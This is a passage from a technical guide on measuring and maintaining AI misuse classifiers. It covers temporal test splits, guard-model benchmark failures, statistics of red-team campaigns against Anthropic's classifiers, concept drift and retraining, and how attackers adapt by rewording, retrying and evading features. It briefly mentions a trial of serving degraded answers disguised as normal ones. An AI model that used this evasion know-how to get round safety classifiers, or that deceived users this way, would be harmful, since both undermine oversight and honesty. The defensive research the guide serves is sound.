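area under time = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring months

With monthly scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45, the averages of neighboring months are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.50. They add up to 1.875, and dividing by three gives 0.625, compared with 1 for a perfect detector. The first and last months count half as much as the others, so the result can differ from the plain average, though the two are equal here.

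A single score for the whole test period doesn't show when performance declines. Over four years, the linear model and the neural network scored almost the same, 0.50 and 0.49. But the network scored higher in the second year, 0.55 to 0.51, and lower in the third, 0.35 to 0.39. In the 2019 study, a neural network seemed to hold up better over time, but that advantage disappeared with two more years of data. A misuse team should also look at monthly scores, and its test data should cover at least as much time as it expects to leave between retrainings.

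Monthly scores are also noisy when there are few positives. If each month's test set has eight cases of misuse, a classifier that catches 80% of misuse on average will catch between four and eight of them in nearly every month. A drop from 88% to 63% means it caught five cases instead of seven, which could be chance.

### Other ways to get a flattering result

*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers trained at least partly on information that would not be available in practice. Biggio's commentary on base rates accompanied this review.

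In one experiment, Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. A linear detector had a recall of 96%. When the malicious apps came from Google's store too, recall fell to 85%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. A misuse classifier trained on testers' attacks and customers' harmless requests could similarly learn to tell testers from customers.

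Teams can also leak information from the test data into the classifier. The longer version of the review, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), warns against using test data to choose features or thresholds and against removing test cases whose labels are uncertain. A misuse team should set its threshold on separate data and keep borderline exchanges in the test, perhaps reporting those results separately.

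Arp and colleagues recommend comparing every complex system with a simple one. In a two-hour recording of network traffic they examined, all harmless activity seemed to stop once the attack began, and a rule that only counted data packets did better than a set of neural networks. If a list of alarming words does nearly as well as a misuse classifier on a test, the test is probably too easy to show whether the classifier is any good.

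Flawed tests can also make it impossible to tell which method is best. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found careful studies of intrusion detectors that contradicted each other. In one, a method based on decision trees beat neural networks, with 99.9% accuracy against 98%, while in others, different kinds of neural network did best. Le thinks differences in test design explain the contradictions better than differences between the methods.

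### Splitting data for a misuse classifier

Splitting by date is not enough for AI misuse, because one attack idea can produce thousands of similar prompts in a day. Suppose a team has a language model write 20 versions of each of 100 attacks, then puts a random 80% of the 2,000 prompts in the training data. Almost every test prompt will have another version of the same attack in the training data. The team will learn whether its classifier recognises paraphrases, but not whether it recognises new attacks.

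| Keep out of training | What the test then measures |
|---|---|
| Everything after a cut-off date | Whether the classifier copes with later traffic |
| Whole attack families, including translations and paraphrases | Whether it recognises an unfamiliar technique |
| Everything written by certain red-teamers | Whether it has learned misuse or one person's habits |
| One data source at a time | Whether it relies on the quirks of a source |

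For the split by date, both harmful and harmless test cases should come from after the cut-off. The training data should include only labels that had arrived by the cut-off, since a label that an investigator added two months later would not have been available. If the classifier is built on a language model, that model may already have been trained on published attack prompts. Using unpublished test prompts avoids this problem.

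Anthropic used the third kind of split for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It compared probes and classifiers on roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges from people whose work was not in the training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests a safety filter on six new threats, using cases from a live service. It excludes from the test the 30 or more examples of each threat that start the training process. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes similar precautions in recent work on hidden-instruction attacks, including removing examples duplicated across datasets and using one fixed threshold with a low false positive rate for every test.

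A team with few positives may be reluctant to hold any back for testing, but it can rotate which ones it holds back. With 60 positives in six attack families, it can train six classifiers, each leaving out a different family, and test each on the family left out. It can then train the final classifier on all 60. It should report the detection rate for each family separately, because five families at 100% and one at 40% still average 90%.

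### How guard models do on unfamiliar tests

Several companies publish *guard models*, classifiers that other developers can use to screen prompts and replies. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that good results on one benchmark are a poor guide to results on another, although some of the most dramatic figures are misleading.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), the most careful comparison, trained probes on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 attacks and harmless texts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Across four language models, AUC dropped by between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

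Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with up to 97% accuracy. Some of the drop in AUC may arise because the lower figure pools scores from many separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. But accuracy also fell within individual datasets, by 1 to 25 points. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none improved average accuracy by more than a point.

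In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. A version of IBM's Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

These accuracy figures are not comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only ten of the new ones were. A model that flagged nothing would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Recall, which can be estimated from Young's other figures, did fall sharply for Qwen3Guard, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall was about 22% on the public prompts and 19% to 27% on the new ones, so its apparent decline came almost entirely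 from the mix of prompts. The Granite model with the smallest drop wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts, so the small drop does not make it a safer choice.

The labels on the new prompts are also open to dispute. In one prompt that Young counts as harmful, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks about the process for accessing a supplier database. A guard model could reasonably let that through. Young acknowledges that the small set may favour attacks that Young expected to succeed, and that the drop doesn't prove the public prompts were in the models' training data.

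*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A small detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, but the detector probably failed because it was built for a different task. ProtectAI designed it to catch prompt injection, in which text contains instructions meant to hijack an AI system, while the unseen set tests for plainly harmful requests. Fomin also found that it caught none of the harmful requests in that comparison. This failure is still a serious problem for a company that buys the detector to stop misuse.

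Guard models also perform poorly on records of AI agents' work, which are longer than chats and include the output of software tools. In *AgentDoG* (2026), general language models beat existing guard models on three sets of these records, and one guard model's recall was below 10%. *UniGuard* (2026) found that a model specialised for agent records did well on them but worse when it had to apply written policies, and that a model specialised for applying policies had the opposite weakness. A company should therefore test a guard model on its own kind of traffic before relying on it.

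### What small counts can prove

If a classifier flags none of *n* independent harmless exchanges, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*, by the same reasoning as for the base rate. No false flags in 30,000 exchanges therefore puts the rate below 0.01%. That is enough to rule out the lenient setting's rate of 0.05%, but not to show that the rate is below the strict setting's 0.002%. Showing that would take 150,000 exchanges without a false flag, and a classifier with a true rate of 0.001% would pass that test only 22% of the time. It would be better to use a larger sample and allow for a few false flags.

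The exchanges also need to come from many users. A sample of 30,000 exchanges from only 300 users may include no virologists, even though one virologist could produce dozens of false flags in a week.

Small samples of attacks leave even more doubt about recall. If a classifier catches all 20 attacks in a test, its true recall could still be as low as 86%. Comparing two classifiers on the same attacks helps, because the team can ignore every attack on which they agree. Suppose one catches 90 of 100 attacks and the other catches 85, with ten caught only by the first and five only by the second. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time, so the five-point lead is weak evidence that the first is better.

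### Estimating what the classifier misses

Red-team attacks may not resemble real ones, so a team would also want to know the classifier's recall on live traffic. In the running example, the lenient setting misses five harmful exchanges a day among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random, which would take them 33 days, they would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a miss. If they found none, the team would know only that there are probably fewer than 3,000 misses a day. Since the classifier catches 95 harmful exchanges a day, its recall could be as low as 3%.

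Reading more of the exchanges with high scores gives a much better chance. Each miss that reviewers find then stands for others they did not read:

estimated misses = the sum, over the misses found, of 1 / (chance of selecting that exchange)

The table divides 10,000 checks among three groups of unflagged exchanges from one day. It assumes two misses in the highest-scoring group, two in the middle group and one in the rest.

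| Unflagged exchanges | Misses | Checks | Expected finds | Misses that each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with the highest scores | 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Next 90,000 | 2 | 4,500 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Remaining 9.9 million | 1 | 500 | 0.00005 | 19,800 |

The chance of finding at least one miss is now 77%. Repeating the exercise would give a useful estimate for the top two groups but almost no information about the third. If reviewers found no misses in 500 checks, there could still be up to 59,000 in the remaining 9.9 million exchanges. If they found one, the estimate would rise by 19,800. Sampling by score therefore works for misuse that the classifier partly recognises, but it can't reliably measure well-disguised misuse with a very low score.

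Misuse found independently of the classifier gives another estimate of its recall. If investigators following outside tips find 20 harmful exchanges and the classifier had flagged 15 of them, its recall is about 75%, with a plausible range of 51% to 91%. This works only if the tips don't favour cases that are easy or hard for the classifier to detect. Crude attackers probably leave more traces and are easier for the classifier to catch. If so, the true recall is lower than this estimate.

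### Red teaming as a measurement

Testing on old attacks can't show how well a classifier will resist people who are trying to beat it. Biggio points out that researchers have to simulate attacks on the particular system they are testing. Anthropic did this for each design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by paying outsiders to look for weaknesses. It counted a vulnerability as serious if a single attack got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

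The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts and treat every attempt as independent.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
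| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The last system's rate is about a quarter of the first's, but it is based on a count of one, so its interval is very wide. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about 15% of the time. The newer system may well be stronger, but these counts alone don't establish that.

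The real uncertainty is greater because attempts are not independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and those variations tend to succeed or fail together. An "attempt" here is any query from a participant who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so it need not be a serious attack. Suppose 100 people made the 198,000 attempts and one of those people succeeded. The success rate per person would be 1%, with an interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, which is arguably more useful to a company worried about determined individuals.

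The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and stopped charging queries against participants' credits. Free queries may lead people to try more variations of each idea, which would lower the rate per attempt even if the system were no stronger. The classifiers protected different models, though *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that this made little difference.

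A finding of zero successful attacks depends on who was looking for them. No participant in the reward programme found an attack on the cascade of two language models that yielded sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A fairer comparison would assign red-teamers at random to the old or new system and give both groups the same questions, rewards and time limit. The company could then compare how many people succeeded and how many hours they needed. Red-teamers should attack the complete service, not just the classifier, because Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software could also let attacks through.

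## Detecting drift and retraining

A classifier that passes its tests before release can be out of date within months. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 over the next six months. A misuse classifier can decay in the same way, and the company running it may not notice, because hardly anyone reports the misuse that gets through.

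### What can change

The table separates four kinds of drift, which need different repairs. The AI examples in the first three rows are invented.

| What changes | Fraud or spam | AI misuse | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Spam goes from 32% to 90% of one person's daily mail | A group banned elsewhere moves to this service | Precision changes, recall doesn't |
| Harmless traffic | Christmas shopping | Students ask about a virus during an outbreak | More false alarms |
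| Harmful traffic | A new kind of scam letter | Attackers hand whole tasks to AI agents instead of asking questions | Recall falls |
| Policy | A bank starts counting payments that customers were tricked into making | Biology questions that Opus 5 answers go to a weaker model on Opus 5.5 | Old labels become wrong |

If only the base rate has changed, the odds correction described earlier is enough, without retraining. After a policy change, the training examples need new labels, because a classifier retrained on the old ones would still apply the old policy.

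Awad and Sengar call drift "virtual" when the inputs change but the probability that any given input is harmful stays the same. They say it may need no response, which is true if the classifier already judges the new inputs correctly. But the drift was only virtual when the nuclear classifier wrongly flagged discussions of the news.

Changes in harmful traffic are the hardest to see. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years. Their best detector at the start, which used boosted decision trees, had these average results:

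| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

The false positive rate fell while the detector was failing, so a team that judged its classifier by users' complaints would have thought the classifier was getting better.

Haque and colleagues also saw F1 fall sharply from 2023 to 2024 and attribute this to drift. Part of the fall may simply reflect the drop in their malware count from 7,892 to 794. If a detector caught 36% of malware and flagged 1.3% of 50,000 harmless apps in both years, that drop alone would lower its F1 from 0.50 to 0.33. Teams should therefore track recall and the false positive rate separately before deciding to retrain a classifier.

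### When the main model changes

AI services have a source of drift that banks and mail providers lack, because the company regularly replaces the model that the classifier protects. Users ask the new model for different things. For example, a model that can complete a day's worth of programming work attracts long sessions full of code, even if its predecessor mostly got short questions. The new model's replies also differ, which matters if the classifier reads them.

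The problem is worse for probes, because a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. In a new model, the same activation may respond to something else, and a larger model may have more activations. A probe might work nearly as well after a minor update, but the team can't assume that it will.

The team should therefore keep the text of its labelled exchanges, not just the activations. Before launch, it can run the text through the new model, train a new probe on the resulting activations and set a new threshold, all without new labels. However, the stored replies came from the old model, so the team also needs exchanges from internal testing to check the probe on the new model's own replies.

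### Noticing drift with few labels

Counting flags is the easiest way to check for drift. At the lenient setting, the service in the running example flags about 5,095 exchanges a day, give or take about 70 by chance. If a news event doubled the false positive rate, the count would jump to about 10,000. But if recall fell from 95% to 36%, as in the last row of the table above, the count would fall by only 59, which is too little to distinguish from chance. It helps to count flags separately for each subject and language, and to track the whole range of scores, since a shift can appear below the threshold first. None of these checks reveals a new attack that gets a low score.

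A more sensitive check is to train a second classifier to tell old traffic from new. If it succeeds, the traffic has changed. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) did this for every pair of days in three months of Belgian shop payments. For each pair, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day and tested whether it could tell which day other payments came from. The days fell into four groups: ordinary weekdays, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays.

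The method had detected differences between types of day. Adding the type of day as a feature raised the fraud detector's average score for precision and recall only from 0.199 to 0.204, and lowered it in two of the five test weeks. Differences unrelated to misuse would be an even bigger problem in AI traffic. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 20,000 has about a one in five chance of containing a harmful one, so any difference the second classifier finds will almost certainly concern harmless use. Comparing only flagged exchanges makes it easier to detect a change in attacks, but only in attacks that the misuse classifier still flags.

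Reviewers can also read a random sample of exchanges every day. The sample size and selection method have to stay the same, or a change in the results may come from the sampling. At 15 exchanges a day, reviewers read about 450 a month, so if questions about one virus went from 2% to 6% of traffic, they would see about 27 in a month instead of nine. The sample can also show when reviewers have begun to apply the policy differently, but it is far too small to find new misuse.

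If labels arrive quickly, a program can monitor the classifier's error rate directly. Ceschin and colleagues describe a method that starts training a replacement when errors reach a warning level and switches to it when they reach a second, higher level. In their test, described earlier, drift detection did badly when labels were a day late, and an AI company waits much longer for most of its labels.

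### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also decline to judge inputs that are unlike its training data. Two malware systems, Transcend and its successor Transcendent, do this. As Chen and colleagues explain, Transcendent first measures how strange each new case is compared with the training data. It then takes a set of cases with known labels and calculates

credibility = share of known cases with the predicted label that are stranger than the new case

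Suppose a classifier labels an exchange harmless, but only ten of 2,000 known harmless exchanges are more unusual than it. That share, 0.5%, is the label's credibility, and a system that rejects anything below 1% would set the exchange aside for review. A second measure, confidence, is one minus the credibility of the opposite label, so it is low when the exchange also fits the other class well.

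The workload is a serious obstacle for an AI service. About 1% of ordinary harmless exchanges will have a credibility below 1%, because some harmless exchanges are odder than others. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that is 100,000 a day. Reducing this to 300 would require a cut-off of 0.003%, and the company would need well over 33,000 known harmless exchanges to measure it. A stronger model could read the rejected exchanges first.

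A new attack may also resemble cases the model already knows. Chen and colleagues trained a model to place similar apps close together, using harmless apps and two families of malware. When a third family appeared, about half of its apps landed in or near the harmless region. A rejection system that measures distance from known cases would fail to flag those apps. More generally, Ceschin and colleagues point out that no model can recognise an attack as malicious if the features it uses capture nothing that makes the attack malicious.

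Chen and colleagues addressed this by teaching the model that all malware has something in common. Training aimed to place two apps from the same family as close together as possible, two malicious apps from different families within a distance *m*, and a malicious and a harmless app at least 2*m* apart. The model then placed the new family among the other malware. This approach could suit a general misuse classifier, but it suits a narrow one less well. Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier, for example, had to learn that a request for a phishing email was outside its subject.

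CADE, an earlier system that also measures distance from known classes, performed very differently on two datasets. Haque and colleagues report an F1 of 0.89 on apps from 2012 to 2018 but only 0.44 on their own longer collection. CADE wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps in the first dataset and 17% in the second.

All these checks can miss an attack that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Evidence of such attacks has to come from other sources, such as red teams, outside tips, or a newer model searching stored conversations. One confirmed miss can justify retraining even if all the checks look normal.

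### What retraining gains

Kan and colleagues compared several remedies on the four years of Android apps they used to test for drift, scoring each by the area under time for F1. In the middle rows, the researchers took the apps that the detector classified with the least certainty each month and added them to its training data with correct labels.

| Method | Labels over four years | Linear model | Neural network |
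|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label 1% of apps each month | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Never update, but reject unfamiliar apps | 0 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling 1% of apps gave almost half the improvement of labelling all of them. Rejection needed no labels for training, but it set aside apps that someone then has to check. There were 29,391 of these with the linear model (15% of the total) and 35,127 with the neural network (17%). The scores presumably leave out the rejected apps, which makes rejection look better than it would to a user waiting for a verdict.

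Rejection worked much better at first. Over the first two years, the neural network scored 0.78 with rejection, about the same as with 25% of apps labelled. Over all four years, it scored far lower with rejection than with those labels. Rejection can keep an ageing classifier usable while the team prepares a new one, but it doesn't replace retraining.

How quickly a classifier's performance decays depends on what it detects. Kan and colleagues found much less drift in Windows programs, and the F1 of a detector for malicious PDF files barely changed over ten weeks. A misuse team should measure decay separately for each kind of harm.

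Chen and colleagues caught more malware than earlier methods using a small number of labels. On apps from 2013 to 2018, their detector missed 9% of malware with 200 labels a month, while the best earlier method missed 14%. A detector that they never updated missed 38%. On a newer collection, tested from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, their method still missed 28% with the same number of labels, and the best earlier method missed 40%.

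Chen and colleagues took their labels from later antivirus results, so their simulated analysts were probably better than real ones. At 200 labels a month, they also labelled about 5% of the apps in a typical year, a far larger share than an AI company could label. *CITADEL* (2025), which presents a system that learns partly from unlabelled apps, argues that earlier methods assume a steady supply of labels and that their tests cover too short a period.

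Some of a classifier's drop in performance over time may come from its threshold rather than from what it has learned. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 858,859 apps, using the contents of the app file, its behaviour when run, and the structure of its code. When a boosted-tree detector used only the file contents, its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.36 in the years furthest from its training data, but its AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. The detector could still rank malware above harmless apps fairly well, so a new threshold might have recovered part of the loss. Combining all three kinds of evidence raised F1 in those years to 0.48 but made no difference in nearer years.

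### When to retrain

A team can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for a sign of drift. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared the two on Android malware. They sorted each family's apps by date and split them into batches of 50. In one version, they clustered the apps in each pair of neighbouring batches and retrained when the clusters became noticeably more or less distinct. A neural network that they never retrained was right 82% of the time. Retraining it on every batch raised this to 97%. Retraining only when they detected drift gave 95% and required 58% fewer models to be trained.

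This is a much easier problem than detecting misuse. The detectors only had to distinguish between malware families, and the correct labels were available immediately. The researchers also tuned their models on the test data, so their results are, as they acknowledge, an upper limit on performance.

The saving is also worth less to an AI company, because retraining a probe takes little compute and most of the effort goes into labelling and checking. A trigger based on traffic will also miss attacks that the classifier scores as harmless. It is safer to retrain on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and also after a policy change, a new main model or a confirmed miss.

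Scheduled retraining doesn't help with new attacks unless new positives have arrived. Letting the classifier label its own training data is a dangerous way to make up for missing positives. Chen and colleagues mention a malware detector that updated itself this way, and later work found that it quickly corrupted its own training.

Retraining can start from scratch or continue from the previous version. Continuing gives more influence to the newest examples, which a large store of old ones would otherwise outweigh. With 200 labels a month, it cut the share of malware that a standard neural network missed from 20% to 16%. But in one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, an improved version of CADE missed 43% of malware when it continued from the previous version and 30% when it started from scratch, so a team should try both.

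### What to keep and what to drop

Many systems train on a *sliding window* of recent data. The card-fraud system described earlier kept about two weeks of investigators' labels, which was feasible because each day brought dozens of new frauds. If an AI company confirms three serious cases a month, a 90-day window contains only nine positives. Harmless exchanges are so plentiful that one day's traffic can replace all those in the training set.

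It makes sense to keep old positives for years and delete most old negatives. Old attacks come back, as Fawcett saw with spam, and attackers have a reason to retry any that the classifier no longer detects. Old harmless traffic is mostly about outdated products and news, and deleting it means storing fewer innocent people's conversations.

Haque and colleagues tested how much a detector forgets. They updated a neural network year by year in three ways and measured its average F1 over every year in the collection.

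| Updated through | New year's data only | New data plus a few old examples | All data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2020 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 2024 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 2025 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The last row is the most relevant to AI misuse, because the 2025 data contained only 23 malicious apps. That shortage lowered the first detector's score by ten points but didn't lower the score of the one trained on all the data. The test gives old and new years equal weight, so it measures how well a detector retains what it learned and doesn't prove that old examples improve detection of the latest malware.

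A few old examples were not enough for the harder task of naming the malware's family. After the 2024 update, the detector with all the data scored 0.82, and the other two scored about 0.13. If storage is limited, the choice of examples matters. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes MADAR, a method that keeps a mixture of typical and unusual old samples. Misuse positives are so few, though, that a company can normally keep them all.

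Antivirus engines now classify 5% of Haque and colleagues' malware from 2017 as harmless. A policy change can also make old misuse labels wrong, so the team should relabel its stored examples whenever the policy changes. It also shouldn't combine three years of positives with one month of negatives, because the classifier could learn that anything resembling an old conversation is harmful, much as Kan and colleagues' detectors could distinguish old apps from new ones. Keeping a small sample of harmless exchanges from each past period, including the hard negatives, reduces that risk.

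### Releasing a new version

A retrained classifier can perform better on average but worse on some important cases. The following steps, taken in order, give the team several chances to notice this.

1. *Freeze a regression set.* Set aside a few past attacks from every known family and never train on them. Kan and colleagues note that antivirus companies may want to test on older threats too. If every candidate catches the whole set, the set is too easy or has leaked into the training data.

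2. *Retrain and run the regression set.* Compare results attack by attack, because a total can hide a loss. Suppose the old version catches 190 of 200 attacks and the new one 191. If the new version misses eight that the old one caught, and all eight belong to one family, it has forgotten that family.

3. *Test on the newest period.* Use attacks and harmless traffic from after the training cut-off, with both versions set to the same false positive rate. A candidate that does well on the regression set but badly here has learned too little about recent attacks, perhaps because their labels arrived too late for training.

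4. *Run a shadow deployment.* Anthropic did this for a month with its production cascade. Problems that a small test set misses appear here as a jump in flags for one subject, language or business customer, or as slow responses under full load.

5. *Compare disagreements.* Two versions can flag the same number of exchanges but not the same ones. Suppose each flags 5,100 a day and they share only 4,000. Reviewers can read 150 of the 1,100 that only the old version flagged and 150 of the 1,100 that only the new one flagged. If three in the first group are harmful and none in the second, the new version is probably losing about 22 harmful exchanges a day. Exchanges that neither version flags stay out of sight.

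6. *Release in stages.* With 1% of traffic, the new version should flag about 51 exchanges a day, so a doubled false positive rate would probably show on the first day. Lost recall would not, since that slice contains about one harmful exchange a day. The company should assign whole accounts to a version. If it assigned each request at random, an attacker could resend a request until it reached the weaker version.

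7. *Keep a rollback.* Store the old classifier together with its threshold and score correction, and practise restoring them, because a missing piece may otherwise come to light only during an emergency. This matters even more for an urgent patch after a new attack, which may have to skip the slower steps. A probe can't go back to an earlier version trained on a different main model, so each new model needs a separate text classifier ready to take over if its probe fails.

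## Responding to attackers who adapt

Attackers change their behavior in response to a classifier, unlike shoppers, who spend more at Christmas whether or not their bank has a fraud classifier. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who discover that a huge payment is likely to raise an alarm and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. If the bank ignored payment size, the fraudsters would have no reason to switch. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that methods for handling concept drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier.

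A feature can stop working once the defender starts to use it, because attackers adapt. How soon this happens depends partly on what attackers can observe. A fraudster may learn only that a card no longer works, while someone who asks an AI system for help usually sees within seconds whether it has answered.

### Anticipating the attacker's next move

Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. Their filter gives each word points according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags a message whose total exceeds a threshold. Spammers can alter a message, but each alteration costs them something, for instance because the message then sells less. They look for the cheapest alterations that bring the total below the threshold, and make them only if

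cost of the alterations < gain from reaching the inbox

The filter can run the same calculation in reverse. For each message that arrives, it works out which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one:

*P*(message received | spam) = sum of *P*(original | spam) over every original that spammers would send in this form

Suppose a combination of words occurs naturally in one legitimate message in 10,000 and one spam message in 100,000. An ordinary filter treats it as ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. If spammers also rewrite 1% of their other messages to include it, the combination is about 100 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail.

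The model makes the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammers know exactly how the original filter works. It also assumes that the spammers always choose the best disguise but don't expect the filter to anticipate it, and that nobody has tampered with the training data.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows the results when spammers could add up to 20 words to a message and the filter treated a blocked legitimate message as ten times as bad as a missed spam message.

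| Filter and spam | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, disguised spam | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, disguised spam | 93 | 0 |

When spammers could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the anticipating filter missed 164.

The simulated spammers did exactly what the filter predicted, so these results show only how much a correct forecast helps. If spammers would always disguise a certain message, the formula also assigns zero probability to that message arriving undisguised as spam, so the filter lets a plain copy through. This helps it spare legitimate mail that happens to look like spam, but it would also help a careless spammer. An AI service has both careless and careful attackers, so running an anticipating classifier alongside an ordinary one would be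 safer than replacing the ordinary one.

When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the game, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so spammers dropped them. The words then stopped being signs of spam and became useful to spammers again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. Because old attacks can become effective again, this is another reason to keep them in the training data.

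The full calculation can't be done for AI misuse, because nobody can list every way to reword a question and work out how much an attacker would lose by using each one. But a team can still estimate how much an attacker would lose by changing each feature its classifier uses.

### Features that are expensive to change

Facebook chose features partly by how hard they were for attackers to change. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla) describes the software that checked 25 billion user actions a day in March 2011 for phishing, spam and other abuse. In one campaign, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts. When Facebook filtered on the text, the phishers disguised it. Facebook then added users' spam reports and the network addresses that the messages came from. To get round the address checks, the phishers had to send their messages through networks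 of hijacked computers, which is much harder than disguising text.

A feature that catches fewer attacks at first can be the better choice if it works for longer. In an invented example, one feature catches 90% of attacks for two days, until attackers get round it, and 10% after that. Another catches 60% for 20 days before it also drops to 10%. If attacks arrive evenly over a 30-day month, the first feature catches about 15% of them and the second about 43%, but a test on last month's attacks would favour the first. Features that are hard to evade can also become less effective. Stein and colleagues report that phishers eventually used hijacked computers and relay servers routinely, which weakened features based on location.

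Google took a similar approach to advertisements for counterfeit goods, scams and malware. Sculley, Otey and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild*, used inexact text matching so that advertisers could not escape detection just by changing a spelling. They also used features of the advertiser's account and of the web page behind the advertisement. Advertisers can reword an advertisement in seconds, but they can't change the page as freely because they need it to make money.

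Attackers can easily reword a request, but they can't easily change what information they need from the reply. This favours classifiers that check the reply as well as the request. Disguising a request can also mean the attacker gets only part of the answer, as probably happened to many testers in Anthropic's 2025 red teaming.

### Giving attackers less to learn from

Stein and colleagues divide an attack into four phases. In the first, nobody has noticed the attack. In the second, the defender has noticed it and is building a response. In the third, the response works. In the fourth, the attacker has realised that the response works and is preparing a new version of the attack. The defender tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

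Hiding the response from attackers lengthens the third phase. Facebook showed suspected phishers their own messages as if they had been sent, but hid the messages from the intended victims. The phishers could waste a good deal of time before changing tactics.

An AI company can't copy this directly, because the person who asks for the answer also receives it. The company could hide its reaction only by giving a worse answer and presenting it as a normal one, which Anthropic tried in June 2026 and soon abandoned. A milder option is to show the same notice for every block, without the score or the rule that triggered it. The company can also delay any action against the account until reviewers have read the case, so that the attacker can't tell which message led to it. It still has to block the dangerous answer at once. A drawback of vague notices is that honest users learn less about what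 to rephrase or whether to complain.

Attackers also learn by trying again. If each attempt has an independent chance *s* of success, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 63% chance in 1,000. Real attackers should do better, because they learn from their failures. So it is worth limiting how many blocked attempts an attacker can make, even when the classifier is strong. Facebook's attackers responded to limits by opening parallel fake accounts, so a limit on each account makes attacks harder but doesn't stop them.

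Anthropic doubts that any company can rule out every way past its safeguards. It says it aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. For its most capable models, it keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

### Fixing weaknesses quickly

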